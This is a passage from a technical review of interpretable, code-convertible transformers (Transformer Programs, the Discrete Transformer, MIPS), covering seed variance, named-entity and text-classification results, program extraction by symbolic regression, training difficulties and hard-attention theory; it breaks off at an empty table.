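Each figure in the table comes from one selected model, and models trained with other seeds often did much worse. Across seeds, sequence accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% on double histogram, from 24.0% to 39.7% on addition with hints, and from 6.7% to 19.1% on frequency ranking. On plain addition, three of the five models got every test problem wrong.

Lee and colleagues chose the frequency-ranking model by token accuracy, which gives credit for partly correct answers. They therefore passed over a seed with higher sequence accuracy, the share of answers that are entirely correct. The best seed reached 19.1%, while the chosen model scored 16.45%.

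Variation between seeds is also the most likely reason for the conflicting results on double histogram. Suppose one run in five produces a good program. The chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is:

```
1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67
```

If all model sizes were equally promising, a single run would usually fail, but at least one of the 40 runs per task in Friedman and colleagues' search would almost certainly succeed. The published 98.40% therefore shows that training can find a good double histogram program, but gives little idea of how often it does.

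Sorting is much more consistent. Lee and colleagues tested five sorting models, trained on the ordinary data, on all 19,530 possible inputs. The models made between 4 and 20 errors each, so even the weakest was about 99.9% accurate.

### Reliable and unreliable computations

Training works best when the answer at each position depends on a single search or count. Histogram is the clearest case, since one numerical head can do all the counting. Sochirca and colleagues trained a one-layer model to shift every symbol one place to the left, and it reached 100% accuracy. One of its heads learned to copy from the next position, except at the end of the string. Reversing a string takes two steps, but training usually succeeds on short strings.

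The double histogram task requires counts of counts. Training sometimes finds a nearly perfect program and sometimes one whose full output is wrong on most inputs. Results are poor even with the best seed on frequency ranking, where the model has to count each symbol, compare the counts, break ties by order of appearance and put each symbol in the right place. Run-length encoding, which turns `aaabcc` into `a3b1c2`, is difficult in a similar way because each letter's place in the output depends on how many groups came before it. Sochirca and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.79 for a one-layer model.

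Addition requires carrying. In 45 + 55, the ones column produces a carry, which raises the tens column from 9 to 10 and produces another carry. Lee and colleagues wrote an addition program by hand that passes carries from layer to layer and needs n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers. Some of their trained models had the four layers this requires for two-digit numbers. The handwritten program uses a fixed number of digits, so its task isn't quite the same, but a lack of layers is unlikely to explain the failure on its own.

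The cause is less clear for frequency ranking. The handwritten program has only two layers, but its lookup table takes the counts and first positions of all the symbols as input, instead of the usual two variables. The program therefore doesn't show that a model of the sizes trained could solve the task.

The handwritten programs for the Dyck tasks have six layers, two more than the largest models in the main search, so Lee and colleagues also trained six-layer models. On Dyck-1, none of the five seeds beat the earlier best of 98.60%. On Dyck-2, one seed reached 96.50%, slightly above the earlier 95.75%, but the other four scored between 81.90% and 91.70%.

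## Do such models work on natural language?

The synthetic tasks use so few symbols that each can have its own value in a variable. English has far too many words for this, so Friedman and colleagues changed how the network represents its input. They then trained Transformer Programs to find names in news reports and to classify short texts. The programs did about as well as small ordinary transformers on most of these tasks. But they were much worse at finding names than models pretrained on large amounts of text.

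### Fitting 10,000 words into small variables

For the language tasks, Friedman and colleagues kept the 10,000 most common words and replaced all others with a single unknown-word token. If one variable held the whole word, it would need 10,000 values, and a single predicate matrix would have 100 million entries. The network instead describes each word with several smaller variables. In the best model for finding names, each word has four variables with 32 values each, which gives this many combinations:

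```
32 × 32 × 32 × 32 = 1,048,576
```

That is about 105 combinations for every word in the vocabulary. Two variables would give only 1,024 combinations, so many words would have to share one.

Training chooses a value of each variable for every word. It starts from GloVe, a published set of word vectors with 300 numbers each. The vectors come from a large collection of text, so words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Training then adapts the choices to the task, and the finished program contains a table of each word's values.

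Each value of a variable therefore stands for a group of words, about 310 on average. These are some of the most common words in eight of the groups for one variable, `var3`, in the name-finding program:

| Value | Common words in the group |
|---|---|
| 0 | German, television, Foreign, newspaper |
| 1 | the unknown-word token, Johnson, Morris, Service |
| 2 | the start and end markers, Bank, York, Commission |
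| 3 | at, AT, In, Saturday, match, At |
| 6 | Akram, TORONTO, BALTIMORE, BOSTON |
| 7 | said, has, other, shares |
| 9 | Australia, France, Spain, England |
| 10 | Netherlands, Finland, countries, Kurdish |

Group 9 looks like a list of countries, and group 3 consists mostly of prepositions. Group 2 is odder because it includes "Bank", "York" and "Commission", which often come at the end of a longer name, but also the markers for the start and end of a sentence. The groups have no labels, so a reader has to guess what they mean from their members. Each group also reflects only one of the four variables that describe a word, so "France" and "Spain" have the same value here but may differ in the other three.

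Two words can share the same combination of values even when there are enough combinations for every word to have its own. Friedman and colleagues print part of the table from a program that classifies questions, and "when" and "date" have the same values for all four variables shown. If the program has no other word variables, it can't tell these two words apart. This may do little harm in that task, because both words suggest that the answer is a date.

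### Finding names in news reports

Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and classifying them. In an example from *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, "Ekeus" is a person, "U.N." is an organisation and "Baghdad" is a location. The English data for this task comes from Reuters news articles and has a fourth category for miscellaneous names.

The model gives every word one of nine labels. The first word of a location name gets B-LOC, and any later words in the name get I-LOC, so "New York" becomes B-LOC I-LOC. The other three categories of name have their own pairs of labels, and O marks words outside any name.

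The data set has 14,041 training and 3,453 test sentences. Friedman and colleagues removed those longer than about 30 words. They used only categorical heads, with one feed-forward module per layer. The best model has two layers with eight heads each. Its residual stream ends up with 23 variables, including the four word variables and the position.

Precision is the share of the names marked by the model that are correct, and recall is the share of the real names that it finds. A name counts only if the model gets its type and all of its words right. The usual summary is the F1 score:

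```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-word baseline | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The baseline gives each word the label it had most often in the training data, regardless of context. It has the highest precision of the three but misses almost half of the names. The Transformer Program has similar precision and finds many more names.

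Friedman and colleagues see the program's advantage over the baseline as evidence that the program uses context. This is probably right, but the program also had GloVe vectors, which the baseline lacked. Testing a version without attention heads would have shown how much context and the vectors each contributed.

Lai-Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar results. Plain Transformer Programs had an F1 of 75.8, and standard transformers had 66.6. Their own adaptive version had 75.1, so their changes didn't improve the score, although its program was slightly shorter. The plain program labelled 94.2% of individual words correctly. Most words in a news report aren't part of a name, so this figure can be high even when a model misses many names.

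Surprisingly, the more restricted network did better, even though ordinary transformers were ahead on most of the synthetic tasks. The restrictions may have made it harder to memorise the training sentences, but neither group tested this explanation.

### Pretrained models on the same task

Both networks in this comparison were small and, apart from the GloVe vectors, learned only from the 14,041 labelled sentences. Most modern systems for this task start from a model pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an F1 of 91.7 for a system built on BERT, a pretrained transformer from 2018. *NameTag 3* (Straková and Straka, 2025) reports 94.1 for a pretrained model with 355 million parameters, further trained on names in many languages.

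The highest score they cite is 94.6. According to *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025), that model also trained on the validation sentences, so its score isn't fully comparable with the others. The Transformer Program's score isn't either, because Friedman and colleagues left out long sentences. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 15 to 18 points.

The standard transformer is even further behind, at 70.5. A Transformer Program can therefore match or beat a small transformer trained on little data, but this doesn't show whether a large pretrained model could work under the same restrictions without losing much performance.

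Straková and Straka also tested a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 on the task, without training it on the labelled sentences. It scored 68.0 with no examples in the prompt and 74.0 with five, both below the Transformer Program's score. The Transformer Program had learned from thousands of sentences how the annotators label names, while DeepSeek-R1 had at most five examples, so the difference in scores doesn't mean that the Transformer Program has a better command of English.

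### Telling a location from an organisation

The same name can belong to different categories. In a sports report, "BOSTON" may be the city (a location) or its team (an organisation). To see how the program distinguishes these categories, Friedman and colleagues looked for the features whose classifier weights differ most between B-LOC and B-ORG. Many of these features are values of the word's own variables, and others are positions in the sentence or outputs of attention heads.

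One of the heads, `attn_0_3`, copies the `var3` value of the preceding word. If this value is 3, the classifier raises the score for B-LOC.

In "at BOSTON", the preceding word belongs to group 3, so the head provides evidence that "BOSTON" is a location. This is reasonable because a name after "at" or "In" is often a place. But group 3 also contains "Saturday" and "match". If "Saturday" comes directly before "BOSTON", the head provides the same evidence, although a day of the week is little help in deciding whether the name refers to the city or the team. The model would need other variables to distinguish the two.

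Friedman and colleagues describe the program as "a collection of individually interpretable feature functions". The classifier weights the outputs of these functions and adds them up. The program has no general procedure for recognising locations.

Lai-Dang and colleagues describe two typical errors. A program may give a name the wrong type, such as labelling "Apple Inc." as a location, or misjudge where a longer name such as "New York City" begins or ends. They suspect the first error can arise when heads rely too much on neighbouring words and don't use the rest of the sentence.

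### Classifying short texts

The other experiments use four standard data sets. TREC contains questions, which the model sorts into six types by the kind of answer they need. MR contains positive and negative film reviews, Subj contains objective and subjective sentences, and AG News contains news items on four topics. Friedman and colleagues limited the texts to 64 words.

To classify a text, the model averages the final vectors at all positions and passes the result to a linear classifier. If a variable has the value 7 at three of twelve positions, the entry for that value averages 0.25. Without heads and feed-forward modules, the classifier's input would therefore be little more than how often each group of words occurs. Word order can affect the answer only through the variables that the heads and modules add.

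A bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order, is therefore a useful comparison. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with 2023 figures from Friedman and colleagues and 2025 figures from Lai-Dang and colleagues.

| Data set | Bag of words, 2023 | Standard, 2023 | Transformer Program, 2023 | Standard, 2025 | Transformer Program, 2025 | Adaptive, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
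| TREC | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| MR | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| Subj | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| AG News | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 90.3 | 90.0 |

On MR and Subj, the bag-of-words model comes within half a point of the Transformer Program and slightly beats the standard transformer. On AG News, it is 1.2 points behind the program. These three data sets are a weak test of whether a program can use sentence structure, because counting words is nearly enough.

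The small differences between the standard transformer and the plain Transformer Program aren't very informative either. The standard transformer scored 88.6% on TREC in 2023 and 83.4% in 2025, a larger difference than any gap between the two models within the same year.

TREC is the one data set where the Transformer Program clearly beats the bag-of-words model, by 10.8 points. Friedman and colleagues show why with a question that begins "how many people" and later contains "world". On its own, "world" suggests that the answer is a location. But a head in the second layer copies a word variable from near the start of the question, usually from the first or fourth position. For "world", it copies the value 7, which is shared by a group of words including "how", "when", "year", "people" and "date". This value raises the classifier's score for a numerical answer. Most other words in the question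 also get high scores for this type, so the average favours it too.

The group also contains "are", "for" and "there", which have no obvious connection with numbers. The rule is still useful because the first few words of a question usually indicate what kind of answer it needs. But the head only has to look up one feature at a nearly fixed position, as the name-finding head does when it copies from the preceding word. Neither example involves a long chain of dependent steps, as frequency ranking does, and Transformer Programs did badly on that task even with short strings.

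Even for these simple tasks, the programs can be long. The plain TREC program of Lai-Dang and colleagues has 5,520 active operations, compared with 827 for their adaptive version, which is only 0.6 points less accurate. On AG News, the adaptive version only reduces the count from 1,881 to 1,790. When they define program length, they don't mention the table that assigns words to groups. With 10,000 words and four variables, that table has 40,000 entries.

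### Generating text

All these tasks require choosing a label from a short list, whereas a language model repeatedly chooses the next word from its whole vocabulary. As of late 2026, no published transformer appears to both generate text and convert into readable code. Lai-Dang and colleagues say that their framework has no mechanism for producing outputs of variable length, such as translations, and they expect that adding one while keeping the program readable will be difficult. The Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code* is for extracting algorithms, and Huang and colleagues decompile ordinary transformers trained on single synthetic tasks.

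In principle, a Transformer Program could predict the next word, since the model for letters and numbers already reads only earlier positions. But its classifier would need a separate set of weights for every word in the vocabulary. The name-finding program has 23 variables with 32 values each, which makes 736 entries, so it needs about 6,600 weights for its nine labels. With 10,000 possible next words, it would need about 7.4 million. Much of what the model learned about English could then be in those real-valued weights rather than in the code.

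The closest existing system may be a story generator that predicts one character at a time, though it is not a transformer. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, restricted each of its hidden neurons to adding up whole numbers and outputting 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The network reads the last 16 characters and eight more that it retrieves from a memory of the story so far.

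On stories not seen in training, the generator scored 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for an ordinary language model with 260,000 parameters (lower is better). These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 45% and 54% for the correct next character. The generator's calculations are exact but involve 5.7 million nonzero weights. Chawla and Dhiman compile them into the layers of a larger language model rather than into source code.

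## Can the variables be numbers instead of categories?

Transformer Programs do arithmetic by looking up answers in tables, so every input to a feed-forward module must come from a finite list of values. *Weights to Code* removes this restriction. The variables in its Discrete Transformer are real numbers, and its feed-forward parts learn formulas instead of tables. The resulting programs are short, but the researchers infer them from how each component behaves on sample inputs, whereas the code of a Transformer Program is translated directly from the weights.

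### A residual stream of single numbers

At each position, the residual stream is a list of numbers. It starts with the input, and each component appends one number. Gates determine what each component reads, as in a Transformer Program.

An attention head copies one number from one position. Its query and key are also single numbers, which is too little information for a useful dot product, so the network first turns each into a vector. It learns a vector for each of several points on the number line and blends the vectors of the two nearest points. With points at 0 and 10, the number 3 gets 70% of the first vector and 30% of the second. The head adds a learned amount to each dot product, depending on the distance between the two positions, and then attends to the position with the highest total.

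All nonlinear arithmetic happens in small feed-forward networks called arithmetic units, which usually take two numbers and return one. Each unit is too small to learn a complicated function, so the model has to divide a long calculation among several units.

Finally, a linear layer multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the answer itself rather than a score for one possible answer, so the model needs only one final weight per variable. These weights appear in the program as coefficients.

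The researchers trained each model on a million examples, mostly sequences of ten numbers, to minimise squared error. The gates and attention heads use the gradual transition from softmax to sparsemax that Lai-Dang and colleagues introduced, with the temperature falling from 10 to 0.1. Most models have one or two layers, each with two or three heads and the same number of arithmetic units.

### Inferring the code from behaviour

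To describe a head, the researchers record where it attends on validation data and test two kinds of rule. One is a fixed offset, such as "always read the previous position". The other is a maximum or minimum over a window. With a window of two positions, the maximum rule turns [3, 8, 5, 6] into [3, 8, 8, 6]. If the recorded attention matches a rule often enough, the code uses that rule.

For the arithmetic units, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Ordinary regression only adjusts the coefficients of a formula whose form is fixed, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also searches for the form. The program used here, PySR, keeps a population of candidate formulas, repeatedly alters and recombines them, and favours those that are accurate and simple. The search is manageable because each unit has only two inputs.

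The last step works backwards from the output. It drops variables whose final weights are close to zero, then replaces each remaining variable with its rule or formula until only the input is left. Extraction takes from a few minutes to several tens of minutes per model.

One of the tasks is to find the parity of the last two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. If x is the current bit and y is the previous one, the extracted program amounts to:

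```
unit   = 3.57 · (y − 0.41) · (x − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56 · unit + 0.17 · x + 0.17 · y
```

The model has two heads that both fetch y, and the last coefficient combines their weights of 0.10 and 0.07. Multiplying out the brackets and substituting the first line into the second gives:

```
output = 0.99·x + 0.99·y − 2.00·x·y + 0.01
```

This is very close to x + y − 2xy, which is the researchers' simplified version. Both give the right answer for all four inputs:

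| x | y | Unit | Output of the extracted code | x + y − 2xy | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The small errors arise because the printed coefficients have only two decimal places. A reader would hardly recognise parity in the first version, so the program is understandable largely because of the algebraic simplification.

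### Extracting programs from recurrent networks

The Discrete Transformer follows an earlier system, MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis), which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) applied to recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS doesn't require a special architecture. It trains networks of different sizes, keeps the smallest one it finds that answers a whole test batch correctly, and simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes.

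MIPS then looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. Suppose these states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the states as 1, 2, 4 and 5. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states form four clusters, which MIPS interprets as the four combinations of two bits. After relabelling, the network's update rule is a table of whole numbers or bits, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces it.

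For binary addition, one of the two bits turned out to be the carry. With clearer variable names, the core of the extracted program is as follows, where c and d are the next bits of the two inputs and `^` means exclusive or:

```
sum_bit = carry ^ c ^ d
carry   = carry + c + d > 1
```

This is the usual method of adding column by column. Michaud and colleagues translated the program into a language for formal verification and proved that it matches ordinary addition for all 10-bit inputs.

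MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of the 62 benchmark tasks, all of which the recurrent networks had learned. MIPS sometimes failed because noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table. On other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored a continuous quantity that MIPS couldn't reduce to whole numbers.

### Results on the shared tasks

*Weights to Code* reports results for 24 tasks with whole-number answers. After rounding, the Discrete Transformer's extracted programs have an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of them. The paper reports 1.00 for MIPS on 21, but two of the 24 tasks, the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, aren't among the 62 that Michaud and colleagues list. Of the other 22, MIPS solved 19. The Discrete Transformer solved 18 of those 19 and none of the three that MIPS failed.

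The researchers left the other 40 tasks, such as recognising palindromes, out of the comparison because they couldn't express the rules with general operators like addition and multiplication. The results therefore show that the method usually works when a suitable formula exists, but not how often one exists.

The four tasks below 1.00 are division of a binary number by 3, a simulation of a particle in a magnetic field, balanced brackets and binary addition. The paper gives the mean squared error of the trained networks, and its square root can be compared with the error of the extracted programs:

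| Task | Accuracy of the program | Typical error of the network | Typical error of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by 3 | 0.67 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Magnetic field | 0.02 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Balanced brackets | 0.98 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.158 | 0.149 |

The networks and the extracted code have nearly the same errors, so the networks had probably failed to learn these tasks and the code reproduced their mistakes. In MIPS, the recurrent networks had learned every task, so the failures came during extraction. Restricting the architecture made extraction easier, but it also made the networks harder to train.

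The score of 0.98 on brackets is also less impressive than it looks. The answer at each position is 1 if the brackets so far are balanced and 0 otherwise. In random strings of ten brackets, only about 5.5% of the answers are 1, so if the test strings were random, a program that always returned 0 would score about 0.945.

A one-layer model can calculate a running total, even though the total depends on every earlier number, because the model's input includes its earlier outputs. The extracted program adds each new number to the previous total. This doesn't work as well for brackets, because an earlier answer of 0 doesn't indicate how many brackets are still open.

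MIPS can't be applied to the remaining five tasks, because their variables are continuous. These tasks include an exponential moving average, the height of a falling object and a damped oscillator. An exponential moving average adds a fraction of the new value to a fraction of the old average, so its result is rarely a whole number. The Discrete Transformer's programs for these tasks have typical errors between 0.0000004 and 0.009. Handling such tasks is its clearest advance over MIPS and Transformer Programs.

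### When the structure settles

During training, the researchers tracked the difference in loss between the soft and hard models, and the share of the gates' preferred choices that already matched the final ones. The soft model's loss fell first. The difference shrank slightly later, as the gates settled on their final choices. This delay was clearest on the harder tasks, such as simulating a spring.

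The network therefore learns to produce the right numbers while its gates still blend variables, and becomes a program only as the temperature falls. When Lee and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on addition, the models lost much of their accuracy as the temperature fell.

Extra capacity makes this transition harder. On the spring task, a model with four layers of four heads and four arithmetic units each had a mean squared error of 0.0037 when the temperature fell over 25 epochs, but only 0.0000004 when it fell over 100. Large models also learn the same operation several times. A penalty on the weights of the final layer shortened the spring program from 96 lines to 34, and a program for adding the last two numbers from 78 to 22. The errors stayed low in both cases.

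A model can fail to learn a task if its arithmetic units take too few inputs. A two-layer model with two inputs per unit failed to learn the parity of three bits, although it could in principle have computed the parity of two bits first and then combined it with the third. The model succeeded when each unit had three inputs.

### Steering the model towards another algorithm

Because each component has a limited role, researchers can influence which algorithm the model learns by removing a component or hiding information. To find the larger of the last two numbers, x and y, the model normally uses an arithmetic unit. Its code simplifies to:

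```
max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)
```

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If x is 7 and y is 4, the formula gives 4 + 3 = 7, and swapping them gives 7 + 0 = 7. When the researchers removed all the arithmetic units, the model instead solved the task with attention heads that learned to attend to the larger number and copy it.

In the spring task, the model predicts the position of a mass on a spring from a series of pushes. If p is the position and f is the push, the usual program calculates:

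```
p_t = p_(t−1) − p_(t−2) + f_t
```

The researchers then hid the last two positions from the model, and it learned a different rule:

```
p_t = −p_(t−3) + f_t + f_(t−1)
```

The second rule follows from the first. Applying the first rule one step earlier gives p_(t−1) = p_(t−2) − p_(t−3) + f_(t−1), and substituting this for p_(t−1) cancels the two p_(t−2) terms. Both programs therefore describe the same motion. This kind of control could help a scientist who wants a law in a particular form, but so far the evidence comes from simple tasks whose answers the researchers already knew.

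### Formulas that fit only the training range

A formula can match a network on every test input without expressing the general rule. One of the tasks is to keep a running total modulo 3, which means taking the remainder after division by 3. From a recurrent network, MIPS recovered the rule directly:

```
total = (next + total) % 3
```

MIPS includes the remainder operation `%` in its search. The Discrete Transformer's program for the same task consists of additions, multiplications and divisions. If s is the sum of the previous total and the next number, the program simplifies to approximately:

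```
output = 0.90 − 0.66/(s + 0.59) − 0.56/(s − 2.53)
         + 0.16 · total + 0.15 · next
```

When both numbers are between 0 and 2, s is between 0 and 4, and the formula works. It fails if the total is 2 and the next number is 3:

| s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the formula | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Correct remainder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

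The formula is a curve that passes through the five points the network needed. It is short and has an accuracy of 1.00 on the benchmark, but a reader who didn't know the task would struggle to recognise it as a remainder. The parity formula, x + y − 2xy, has the same limitation. It gives −1 for the inputs 1 and 2, although their sum is odd.

Unlike the code of a Transformer Program, the Discrete Transformer's code may differ from the network even within the training range, because the formulas are inferred from samples and a head only has to follow its rule most of the time. Anyone who wants to rely on the code has to test it against the network.

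The tests for attention heads also detect only the patterns that the researchers thought to include. In the benchmark, heads that matched neither pattern had no effect on the answer. The researchers had to extend the method for two further tasks. They added a test for matching keys for the task of looking up a value by its key, and allowed soft attention for the task of averaging all the numbers so far. Both extracted programs were accurate.

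*Weights to Code* doesn't test the Discrete Transformer on sorting, frequency ranking or natural language, so its programs of a few dozen lines can't be compared directly with the much longer Transformer Programs for those tasks. The inputs in its tests are all numbers, which can be added and compared by size. Words have no natural order, so a model that stored each word as a single number would first need a useful way to assign those numbers.

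## What has kept these models small?

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on sequences of at most eight tokens for most of their synthetic tasks. They also tested a maximum length of 16, then doubled the vocabulary as well. They again searched over the number of layers and heads for both Transformer Programs and standard transformers. On most tasks, both lost accuracy on the longer sequences, and lost more when the vocabulary also grew. The accuracy of Transformer Programs fell much faster, and in the hardest setting it was more than 50 percentage points below that of standard transformers.

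Sixteen tokens is still short compared with the 100-token strings that Weiss and colleagues' ordinary transformers could reverse.

The tests at length 8 were also unusually easy. The version of the reversal task that Lee and colleagues describe has only 19,530 possible inputs, so a training set of 16,000 can contain most of them. With the same special markers, the larger version would allow strings of up to 14 symbols from an alphabet of 13, or about four quadrillion inputs. Rules of thumb that fit the training data may then fail on almost all other inputs. But the same change applied to standard transformers, so it doesn't explain why Transformer Programs lost so much more accuracy.

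The restrictions could cause the extra loss in at least two ways. A larger program involves more choices, and gradient descent may fail to find the right ones. The available operations may also be too weak for some tasks.

### More values, more choices

Tokens and positions are one-hot variables, so k can't be smaller than the vocabulary or the maximum length. Doubling both therefore doubles k, and other quantities grow faster. The table assumes that the maximum length equals k, as in the synthetic tasks:

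| Quantity | Formula | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in a predicate matrix | k² | 64 | 256 |
| Possible predicate matrices for one head | k^k | 17 million | 18 quintillion |
| Lookup table rows, two categorical inputs | k² | 64 | 256 |
| Lookup table rows, two counts from layer 1 | (k + 1)² | 81 | 289 |
| Lookup table rows, two sums from layer 2 | (k² + 1)² | 4,225 | 66,049 |
| Lookup table rows, two sums from layer 3 | (k³ + 1)² | 263,169 | 16,785,409 |
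| Residual stream entries, best sorting model | 26k + 13 | 221 | 429 |

Most of these objects are small for a computer. The exception is the table for sums from the third layer. Conversion to code might require going through nearly 17 million rows of it, although many of them can never occur.

The number of possible predicate matrices grows fastest. Gradient descent doesn't try them one by one, because it adjusts only k² scores. But every row is a separate choice, and a head may need all of its rows to be right. If each row independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect matrix is 66% with eight rows and 44% with 16.

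The model also has to learn each row of a predicate matrix separately. To a person, "attend to the previous position" is one rule, but the matrix needs a separate choice for every position. Learning that position 5 matches position 4 doesn't help the model learn which position matches position 12. This affects much of the learned code. Friedman and colleagues found that most categorical heads in the first layer use position as both query and key.

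Models can still learn with a k of 16. The Dyck programs have that cardinality and label more than 99% of positions correctly, though their tasks are easier in other respects, with at most four bracket symbols and only three possible answers.

### Reversing a string with part of the solution given

To find out where training fails, Friedman and colleagues returned to string reversal, with a maximum length and vocabulary size of 16. They already had a correct two-layer program for this task. The first head finds the end marker, a feed-forward module calculates the mirror position, and the second head copies the token from that position.

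They gave some components of a two-layer model the starting values that this program requires and left the others random. They then trained the model for 100 epochs. The components they could preset were the gates and predicate matrix of each head, and the gates that select the feed-forward module's inputs. Training always had to find the module's internal weights and the final classifier. The table shows the token accuracy of the resulting programs for three random seeds:

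| Preset components left random | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 80.8% | 93.5% |
| Gates of the feed-forward module | 95.1% | 94.1% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Predicate of the first head | 99.1% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 87.1% |
| Gates of the first head | 35.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| Predicate of the second head | 37.9% | 40.3% | 18.5% | 32.2% |
| Gates of the second head | 17.1% | 13.7% | 20.2% | 17.0% |
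| All | 23.2% | 23.6% | 24.1% | 23.6% |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that the model fails if even one attention component starts random, and that attention is therefore harder to learn than the feed-forward module. The second claim is well supported, but the first is too strong. With a random predicate in the first head, one seed still reached 99.1%, and the average was only about six points below that of the fully preset model. Even full presetting didn't guarantee success, as one of those seeds stopped at 80.8%.

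The first head's predicate may be easier to learn because every row has the same correct answer, the end marker. If the row for one token is wrong, the model gets the wrong length only where that token occurs. Training can therefore correct the rows one at a time and gain some accuracy each time.

The feed-forward module's outputs are only labels, so the second head's predicate could use any of the 16! (about 21 trillion) one-to-one pairings between labels and positions, as long as the module used the same one. But the best match for each row of the predicate depends on how the module currently uses its labels, and the best way for the module to use them depends on the predicate. The two components may get stuck at a partial match that neither can improve alone, much like the variables in Gaunt and colleagues' Parity Chain.

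The result for the first head's gates is the strongest evidence of an optimisation problem. In the first layer, a head's three gates have only eight possible settings, one of which belongs to a correct program. The researchers had preset everything else they could, but gradient descent still produced programs with an accuracy of 36% to 44%, although a researcher could have tried all eight settings.

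Lee and colleagues also found that frequency-ranking models did worse when trained on more data, even though more examples of the same kind should not make a task harder to express. Average token accuracy fell from 81.78% with 20,000 requested examples to 69.16% with 50,000, and all five seeds trained on the larger set did worse than every seed trained on the smaller one.

This supports the view of Friedman and colleagues that optimisation is the main obstacle, at least for reversal. The evidence is still narrow, with three seeds per condition. The model also had the minimum number of layers, and Gaunt and colleagues had found that gradient descent works better with spare components. The scores are for discrete programs, so they include any accuracy lost when soft choices were made hard. Optimisation is also tied to size, since models usually learned reversal at k = 8 and the larger k gave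 training more choices to get right.

### What hard attention can't compute

Transformers with hard attention cannot solve some tasks when inputs can be arbitrarily long. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved this for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones.

The proof relies on each head reading from only one position. Fixing a few bits that attract high scores makes the head read from those positions whatever the other bits are. Hahn repeats this layer by layer, leaving most of the bits free to vary. The output then depends on at most c of the free bits, where c doesn't grow with the length of the string.

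Suppose c is 50, the string has 1,000 bits, and 900 of them are free. Then at least 850 free bits have no effect on the output. Flipping one of these changes the parity but not the output, so the network must be wrong either before or after the flip.

A similar argument rules out Dyck-1. The argument doesn't apply to checking that a string contains only ones, because a single zero makes the answer no and a head can attend to it. It doesn't apply to reversal either, because each output depends on one input token and the length.

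Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) prove in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that hard-attention transformers recognise only languages in the circuit class AC⁰. Circuits for this class consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, have a fixed depth, and grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Parity, Dyck-1 and majority (whether at least half of the bits are ones) lie outside AC⁰, so these transformers cannot recognise them.

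The limit depends on how a head handles ties. If it averages all the positions with the highest score instead of choosing one, it can solve majority by averaging the bits and comparing the result with one half. It can then also recognize Dyck-1. According to *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021), this kind of attention has a higher limit, which corresponds to circuits that also contain majority gates.

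A Transformer Program's categorical heads use hard attention, but Hahn's argument doesn't apply to its numerical heads, because they count matches. To compute parity, one numerical head can count the ones, and a lookup table can mark each count as even or odd. The table needs nine rows for eight-bit strings.

The fixed maximum length makes it possible to compute parity even without counting. In the first layer, each position copies the next bit and uses a table to look up the parity of the pair. In the second layer it copies the result from two positions away, which covers four bits, and in the third from four positions away, which covers eight. The number of bits covered doubles with each layer, so 16 bits take four layers and 100 take seven. Consistent with Hahn's theorem, no fixed number of layers is enough for every length, but a Transformer Program only has to handle inputs up to its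 maximum length.

Limited nesting has a similar effect on brackets. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that D + 1 layers of hard attention can recognise balanced strings with brackets nested at most D deep. This helps explain why the models with only categorical variables could exceed 99% token accuracy on Dyck-1, even though hard attention can't recognise that language in general.

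The theory therefore does little to explain why accuracy falls between lengths 8 and 16. Hard attention can easily express reversal, but training still failed on it. Under some additional assumptions, Hahn also found limits for the soft attention used in standard transformers.

### What handwritten programs cost

A task can be possible in principle and still require a large program. Lee and colleagues wrote programs by hand for seven of the benchmark tasks. In the table, V is the number of ordinary symbols and n is the number of digits in each number to be added:

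| Task | Layers | Categorical heads per layer | Numerical heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
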